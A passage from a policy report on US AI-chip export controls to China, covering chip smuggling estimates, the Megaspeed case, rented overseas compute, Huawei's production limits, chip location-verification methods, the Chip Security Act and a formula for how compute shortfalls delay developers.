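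Both methods depend on guesses about what investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes investigators have noticed about a quarter of diverted chips, partly because authorities detect around that share of tax evasion, but it allows for anything between 10% and 80%. Most of the 282,000 H100e in the allegations it collected come from two cases, a prosecution involving the American server maker Supermicro (about 141,000) and reports about a Singapore company, Megaspeed (111,000). When the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

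US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a specific figure for only $510 million worth. A smaller case, over 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal. As of April 2026, courts had not ruled on most of the other allegations on Epoch AI's list.

Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is not proof, because two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons. At the Supermicro case's ratio of computing power to price, that amount would buy about 180,000 H100e. Smuggling of that size through one country would be consistent with Epoch AI's range.

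A smuggled chip is probably worth less to a developer than a legal one. Nvidia won't service it, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Orders of that size are enough for research or running a model, but not for training a leading model.

### The Megaspeed case

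The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to establish what happened to missing chips. The company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. US officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, and the roughly 50,000 missing processors are the main public numerical evidence. They could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

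Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it is a "legitimate and lawful business" that complies with US export controls, and that media reports made claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by late November 2026, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed broke local law.

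The American authorities have also drawn criticism. According to Raj's *Explained*, the investigation began in 2024, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The department put the company on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's sales stopped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted the listing for months, and he asked whether Nvidia had known its client. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Democratic lawmakers are looking into what influence Nvidia had over the Commerce Department's investigation.

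The delay was part of a wider pause in which the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, around the time of the trade truce with China. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the department was holding off on adding DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. If Washington suspends enforcement while it negotiates over trade, smugglers face less risk than the written rules suggest.

Six other companies were added to the list on the same day, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed reportedly rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, which would have let the Chinese developer use the chips while they stayed in Southeast Asia.

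### Rented capacity

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Smaller companies also rent chips. For example, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Chinese firms can also rent from data centres in the United States, but there is little public information about this.

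Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP expects rented capacity to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, rising from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at more than a third in April 2026 but only a fifth in November. The estimates differ mostly in how much other compute they count. IFP's current figure for rented chips is almost the same as ChinaTalk's April figure, but IFP's total for China is much larger, which makes the rented share smaller.

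Rented chips are disproportionately important because they are newer than most chips inside China and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so if he is right, the companies must have rented the chips or used smuggled ones. DePue published his findings on X, and they are weak evidence unless other researchers can reproduce them.

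The delay in sending data over long distances matters very little between a cluster of rented chips and the engineers who direct it, though delay matters a great deal between chips in the same cluster. In April ChinaTalk cited the long-distance delay in doubting that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, but the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance contradict that claim. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

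IFP called for tighter limits on renting alongside its forecast, so the forecast presumably shows what would happen without the November rule. Early reports suggest the rule is having an effect. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly postponed model releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and data centres in the region have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These reports appeared within weeks of the rule, before its deadline for existing data centres, and they don't show whether customers have left for good.

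### Chinese-made chips

Huawei chips account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese computing power in the ledger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will ship.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in late 2024, before a US ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 750,000 will use slower memory that suits only some of the work of running a model. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million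 H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

The processors are the other limit. SMIC, which makes them for Huawei, has no EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. It also has to throw away more of what it makes. Each chip contains one or more pieces of silicon called dies, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work (the yield) is

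yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. SMIC's true defect rate is not public. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70% for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the formula gives these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
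| Ascend 950, each of two dies | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest die a factory can print | 800 | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 smaller dies than the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which made them for a company that was secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC and has to design for SMIC's yields. As a result, the Ascend 950 is a weaker chip, with about half the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, four years after the H100 first shipped.

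In practice, software widens the gap between Chinese-made chips and Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027. If it succeeds, Chinese-made chips will be more useful to developers than they are today.

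### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government is also keeping Nvidia chips out. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI Who Will Fill the Vacuum* reports that it has required half of the chips in data centres to be Chinese. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and then restricted H20 imports. Lee reports in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs* that Beijing has ordered companies to stop using foreign hardware to develop models, and that this is one reason they train abroad. Beijing has therefore caused some of China's chip shortage itself, and American controls are not responsible for all of the resulting delay.

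These policies give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that they will supply 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030. The broker Bernstein expects Chinese output to exceed domestic demand, according to Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand*. Bernstein's forecast conflicts with Epoch AI's view that memory will hold Huawei back for years. Morgan Stanley's doesn't necessarily, because it is about market share, not how much computing power Chinese developers will have. Chinese companies could supply nearly all of a market that is still short of chips.

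### Whether controls create the industry they fear

Nvidia and other critics say that export controls build up China's chipmakers. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia's chips freely would have little reason to struggle with Huawei's. When Washington took Nvidia's chips away, Huawei gained customers, revenue and engineers who find faults in its software. Beijing also used the controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* found that a vast state project to organise computing power was partly a response to the controls.

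The usual reply is that the Chinese government wanted domestic chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The Institute for Progress expects it to use purchasing rules to maintain demand for domestic chips whatever the US government does. The institute also argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to satisfy the Chinese market, so American sales would add to China's computing power without replacing Huawei's chips.

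Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before the export controls, but critics argue that the controls sped up its development. A government can want an industry for decades without getting one, especially if its leading companies prefer the foreign product. Chinese companies showed that preference by buying 1.5 million H20s while they could, and they still rent Nvidia chips abroad. The controls may have given private companies a reason to help build an industry that until then had been mostly a state project.

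Beijing's rejection of the H20, which the United States was offering to sell, may not support the reply. By then Chinese officials had seen Washington ban one Nvidia chip after another, and they may have restricted the H20 because they expected another ban. The year 2022 is also a poor dividing line, because the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and some of China's effort before 2022 may already have been a reaction to American restrictions.

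Comparing products would give better evidence. If Chinese suppliers have gained ground just as fast in kinds of chip that the United States never restricted, Beijing's industrial policy is probably responsible. If they have gained mainly in restricted chips, the controls are more to blame. Private companies' orders would also help, because state-owned firms may buy Chinese chips on instruction. If private orders for Ascend chips jumped after each new American restriction and fell after each relaxation, that would support the critics. The clearest test would be a year or two in which both governments let companies buy what they liked. If Chinese chipmakers kept investing at the same rate while their customers returned to Nvidia, that would show Beijing's plan did not depend on the controls.

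For the next few years, the answer makes little difference to how much computing power Chinese developers have, because Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, and more customers won't give it more memory or a better yield at SMIC. In the 2030s, it could matter a great deal. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so a government that wants a national lead could be satisfied. But it would also be four to six times the total in the 2026 ledger, and Huawei would make it without American permission. For a government that fears an accident, the relevant measure is how much computing power a dangerous system needs, and a developer could reach that amount without matching Nvidia's customers.

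## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Smuggled and rented chips are usually first sold lawfully to a company in a third country. To close either route, a government has to learn where the chips went after the sale and who is using them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide this work into three parts. End-location verification checks whether chips are still where their licence allows. End-user verification checks whether the companies that buy or rent them are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is running forbidden work on them. This last part requires telling one kind of computation from another, so it needs different tools from the other two.

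Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be working within about a year. BIS, the exporter or a private auditor could run them, although BIS has no system yet for accrediting auditors. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to be short of resources even with that money, so they favour methods that companies can run with existing technology.

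| Method | What happens | Who could run it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Reviewers trace sample shipments through invoices, customs filings and warehouse logs | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors check serial numbers in the data centre | Auditor or BIS | High |
| Fixed cameras | Reviewers watch the site through secure cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
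| Guided video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever a remote auditor directs them | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Random returns | The owner ships named chips to a US office at short notice | Auditor or BIS, with the owner | High |
| Signal delay | Servers time the chip's replies to a challenge | Chipmaker builds it, exporter or owner runs it | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | The exporter looks into a buyer's owners, directors and plans | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
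| Audits of customer checks | An outsider reviews the exporter's checks | Auditor, with BIS | Medium |

The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and tested none of the methods. A high rating means that even a state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade, and a low one means that a moderately well-funded company could defeat it alone. The researchers also judged costs informally, and they give dollar figures only for signal delay.

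### Location from signal delay

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. The check has four steps.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
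4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip sent the reply. The server generates a new number each time so that nobody can record a reply and reuse it later.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the limit is

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

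A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so a chip that hasn't been tampered with can look farther away than it is but not nearer.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chips should be just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts a chip within 200 km of the server. That rules out Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows very little, since the chip could be in Guangzhou or in Johor on a slow connection. Grunewald makes the same limited claim in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*,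 writing that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

The method gives an approximate area rather than an address. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and combining several measurements narrows the location to where the circles overlap, which may still contain several cities. The servers also have to be close to the chips. Southern China begins about 800 km from Bangkok, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok would show that a chip was outside China, but a 10-millisecond reply would not.

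All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can use a cheap computer in Johor to sign replies for a chip in Guangzhou, and the server will receive a fast and valid reply. Without the key, a relay in Johor would have to pass each challenge on to the chip in Guangzhou, and the reply would arrive late. The servers also need protection, because anyone who controls one can fake its measurements.

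Avellar and Grunewald also warn that owners can manipulate the delay. Sending traffic by a roundabout route makes a chip look farther away, and a fast private line can make it look closer than ordinary internet traffic would suggest. The limit calculated above already assumes a straight cable and no waiting, so a fast fibre line does not break it. A radio link could, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. If an owner built such a link, a 10-millisecond reply would prove only that the chip was within 1,500 km.

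A smuggler can evade the check more simply by keeping the chips off the internet. The check also can't locate chips between export and installation, because chips in a crate or warehouse have no connection. Officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate. They would need a list of the chips that should reply, and they would have to accept false alarms from chips that are broken or in storage.

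The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that writing the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which they cite for these figures, also gives a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a scheme and maintain it for several years. The estimates are not independent, because Grunewald works at IAPS, which published both studies. Even $12.5 million is about the price of 370 of the processors that Megaspeed bought. Researchers have built a rudimentary version that works on H100s.

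### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report which country a chip is in. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program reads operating data from the chips without changing anything on them, and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool works with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the two newer generations, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

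Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a public Senate hearing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to "some" of these companies and is meant to show BIS auditors which chips a provider has and where they are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

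The announcement gave no starting date and did not explain how audits would establish a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for a provider that refuses. Nvidia has separately confirmed that it is developing location checks based on signal delay, using its own servers. If BIS relied on those checks, it would depend on Nvidia to report on its own customers.

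Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but it does not say out of how many. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If those were all B200s, they would amount to about 9 million chips, and 100,000 would be roughly 1% of them. Nvidia also doesn't say how many of the covered chips are outside the United States. Until the new duty, customers installed the tool by choice, and those with something to hide were unlikely to install it.

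### Inspections, returns and registries

An on-site inspector doesn't have to trust a network measurement, but does need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not what one site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. But data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted sites in advance, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

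Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of their guides, test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels. The strongest test is to make a running chip sign a challenge, as in the delay method, because a dummy server with copied labels can't produce the signature.

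Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than travelling to it, but someone could replace the camera feed with AI-generated footage. The auditor therefore has to ask for things nobody could have prepared, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Inspecting declared data centres, whether by video or in person, also doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities before 1991 and missed a secret weapons programme.

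Random returns would use the mail instead. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by a commercial courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check them and send them back. Few requests are needed to catch a large theft. If a share *m* of an owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is

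1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Share missing | Requests for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 37% | 5 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |

Megaspeed's unexplained 50,000 processors were about 37% of those it imported. If they had left the country, five requests would have had about a 90% chance of naming at least one of them. Smaller losses are much harder to find this way. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be slight, because data centres already replace failed chips, about nine a year in a fleet of 2,000. But finding a 10% loss in such a fleet would take more than twice as many requests as there are failed chips in a year. A smuggler could also meet the deadline by flying a chip back from China within a day, but would have to do this for every chip requested and get each one past customs.

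Random returns require a registry of serial numbers and owners, as does any system that flags chips that fail to report. A registry would also help officials notice when two companies claim the same chip, or when a reseller buys far more chips than it reports selling. Its accuracy would depend on companies' reports. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and a scattered network of resellers. Each resale adds another company that must report. That company is often foreign, and foreign governments may not help the United States enforce the requirement.

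A host government can ask its data centres where their chips are and who is renting them. Malaysia, for example, imposes disclosure duties on data centres. The companies running them know the answers, and local officials can check those answers against company registers or visit the site. Disclosure can also reveal a tenant's name, which signal delay and serial numbers cannot. But the data centre reports on itself, and its government may prefer not to find a violation that would drive away a large investor.

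These methods work better in combination. Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring signal delay all the time, using video when something looks odd, and visiting the riskiest sites. An owner who wanted to cheat would then have to extract a key, fake a video and build dummy servers, and keep all three consistent.

### Chips that never move

Suppose an operator in Johor buys 1,000 H100s under a valid licence. A server in Singapore gets replies from all of them within 2 milliseconds, inspectors find every serial number, and requested chips reach the embassy on time. The operator then rents the whole cluster to a start-up in Singapore whose engineers report to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The laboratory sends its data to Johor over the internet and gets a trained model back.

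The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, above the November rule's limit of 12 million, so BIS would expect a licence. But no chip has moved, so every location check gives the same result in April as in February, and only information about the customer could expose the arrangement.

Banks call this kind of inquiry "know your customer", or KYC. Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the buyer's ultimate owners, subsidiaries and directors, the addresses where the chips will run, and what the buyer plans to do with them. Exporters would check the names against US government lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and a list of military end users. Software can search company filings for hidden links to a listed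 firm, but it can only find links that someone has recorded.

The start-up in the example might not be on any list and might have a Singaporean director. A careful exporter would still have reason for doubt if the company were a few months old, had no products and could pay for 1,000 chips. BIS calls such signs red flags, and an exporter that notices one has a duty to inquire. The exporter is also not allowed to tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

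Customer checks happen before a sale, so they cannot show what a buyer does later. Because the November rule also applies to new tenants, someone has to repeat the check whenever the tenants change. The data centre is better placed to do this than the chip seller.

The exporter also has a reason to check customers less carefully, because each one it turns away is a lost sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review the exporter's work and that BIS software compare the customer reports with shipping records, which would reveal any buyer with a large delivery and no report. This would catch an exporter that skipped its checks but would do less to catch a competent front company, which is probably why both customer methods get only a medium rating.

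### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these methods. The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 4 December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. These details come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Act's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the Act for the defence bill.

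A chip seller could satisfy the Act in four ways, and the Commerce Department would decide which of them to accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable firm that it still controls all the chips and can account for them;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

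The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Japan but insist on signal checks for a new operator in Malaysia.

| Step | Deadline | If Trump signed on 20 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
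| Final rule and requirement | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| First report on stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 years after the assessment | About December 2030 |

The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips that reached their owners before the rule and stay where they are would seem to fall outside it. By its own terms, the text does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", changes to hardware or any mechanism on chips inside the United States. Required mechanisms would have to show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, so the Johor cluster would pass that check.

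Congress's budget office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Most of that would pay staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. That is enough for roughly ten people, who could supervise reports from chip companies but not inspect the world's data centres.

Some supporters of tracking find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require them. The original bill of May 2025 gave the department 180 days to require a mechanism, and the later text gives it a year. Rehman also wants the bill to require the department to record where each exported chip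 is and who uses it. The June text makes this record optional.

The reporting requirement also became weaker. The March 2026 version, as quoted by Rehman, required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this requirement. Without it, BIS might not find out that a chip had stopped responding.

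### Whether tracking works

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

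His account matters less now that Nvidia has promised to use its own tool for anti-smuggling audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes the company as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". But the association could be right that these checks are untested. A prototype shows that an H100 can answer a challenge, but not how often legitimate chips would fail the check across hundreds of data centres, or how well the keys would withstand attacks by owners with a few hundred million dollars at stake.

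Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law applies. As the Action Fund points out, nobody can supply that proof without deploying the technology. Starting in a few countries where smuggling is common would provide evidence at lower risk, and the June text would allow this approach.

Security specialists worry more about what tracking might add to a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages and that hardly anyone adopted. The comparison is only partly fair, because a chip can sign a random number without giving anyone access to the customer's data. Still, the signing software has to accept messages from outside, and a flaw in it would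 exist on every chip that used it. The same organisation argues that owners can easily fake a device's self-reported location. Delay checks don't rely on such reports, though the Act would let the department accept other mechanisms.

The effect on privacy also depends on the method. The basic delay check confirms where a chip is without sending any other data, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues. Fleet Intelligence also sends operating data to Nvidia, so a European or Malaysian provider that had to use it would reveal more about its business to an American supplier. The June text directs the Commerce Department to work out how the rules would apply in countries with their own data and privacy laws.

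Tracking a chip also doesn't recover it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Act would let officials learn where a chip had gone but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also give whoever issued the licences power over every data centre that used licensed chips, so foreign buyers would have good reason to object.

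The remaining objection is that the checks could hurt sales, because they take time and foreign customers may resent supervision by Washington. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Buyers who wanted to avoid tracking could turn to Huawei, but it has few chips to spare. The June text would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with untracked foreign chips.

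Tracking could help some sellers. Under the June text, the department would recommend where it could relax export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism, so a buyer who accepted supervision might get its chips sooner. Rudometkin said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers in Malaysia win approval.

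## How far a chip shortage delays a developer

Suppose the licences, inspections and customer checks all work and leave a careless developer with far fewer chips than it wanted. The delay is how much longer the developer takes to reach a capability the leader already has than it would have taken with plenty of chips.

A chip shortage can do more than delay a developer. It may also put some capabilities out of the developer's reach for as long as its chips and methods stay the same. The developer may have a model as good as anyone's but too few chips to serve many users. Or it may run fewer experiments, which slows its search for better methods and adds to the delay later. A government that worries about accidents should care most about the delay and the limit on capabilities, because they determine what the developer's models can do. Serving fewer users reduces the developer's revenue, but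 a model that can break into a hospital's computers can do so even if it has few users.

### A formula for the delay

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less computation. If a new method needs only a third of the FLOP, each FLOP does as much as three did before. Researchers combine more hardware and better methods into a single quantity called effective compute.

Suppose the leader has effective compute *E* today, and everyone's effective compute multiplies by *g* each year. A follower uses the same methods but has only 1/*s* of the leader's hardware, so *s* is its shortfall. It has *E*/*s* today and *E* × *g*ᵗ/*s* after *t* years. It catches up with the leader's present level when *g*ᵗ equals *s*, and taking logarithms gives

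delay in years = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined yearly growth factor, *g*, is 15. A fivefold compute shortfall then delays a developer by ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months, and a tenfold shortfall by about 10 months. If only compute grows, the same shortfalls cause delays of about 12 and 17 months.

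| Shortfall | Hardware 5x, algorithms 3x a year | Hardware 3x, algorithms 3x | Hardware 5x only | Algorithms 3x only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so each doubling of the shortage adds the same amount of time, about three months in the first column. If a government manages to turn a fivefold shortage into a tenfold one, it gains those three months, but loses them if smuggling then halves the shortage.

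The delay depends on the follower's own growth rate, since the follower is the one catching up. If its hardware grows only threefold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, both the shortfall and the delay increase. Starting from a fivefold shortfall, the follower would reach the leader's present level in about 9 months, but it would reach the leader's level of two years from now about 14 months after the leader does. Controls that slow the growth of a developer's computing power therefore delay it more over time than a one-off loss of chips does.

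The formula also assumes that the follower learns of each new method as soon as the leader does. If the follower learned of each method six months late, a fivefold shortfall would delay it by nearly 10 months instead of 7.

The hard part of estimating the delay is choosing which shortfall to use. The 16-fold American advantage in training capacity would imply a delay of about a year, but that figure compares countries, and a developer can concentrate its chips on one training run. If a Chinese laboratory put three times as large a share of its chips into its flagship model as an American rival did, the shortfall for that model would shrink to about fivefold. The laboratory could then serve fewer users and run fewer experiments.

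### Checking the formula against real models

Epoch AI publishes a table of models with their release dates, estimated training compute and scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. When a later model matches an earlier one with less compute, the formula treats the difference as the result of better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model should match one trained with 6.4 times as much compute about 20 months earlier.

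| Earlier model (ECI) | Later model (ECI) | Earlier model's compute, as a multiple | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133) | 6.4 | 20 months | 21 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (142) | GLM-4.7, December 2025 (145) | 7.5 | 22 months | 10 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148) | 11 | 27 months | 6 months |
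| Grok 4, July 2025 (147) | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 (146) | 119 | 52 months | 5 months |

The first pair fits, although DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4. In the other three pairs, the Chinese developer caught up, or nearly did, in less than half the expected time. Part of the reason is that training compute is a poor predictor of any single model's score. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and outscored it with about an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. A developer can also match a model trained with far more compute by copying some of what that model learned, or by preparing its own model for the benchmarks. The formula describes a developer that does neither, so it overstates the delay in test scores for one that does both.

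### Measured gaps

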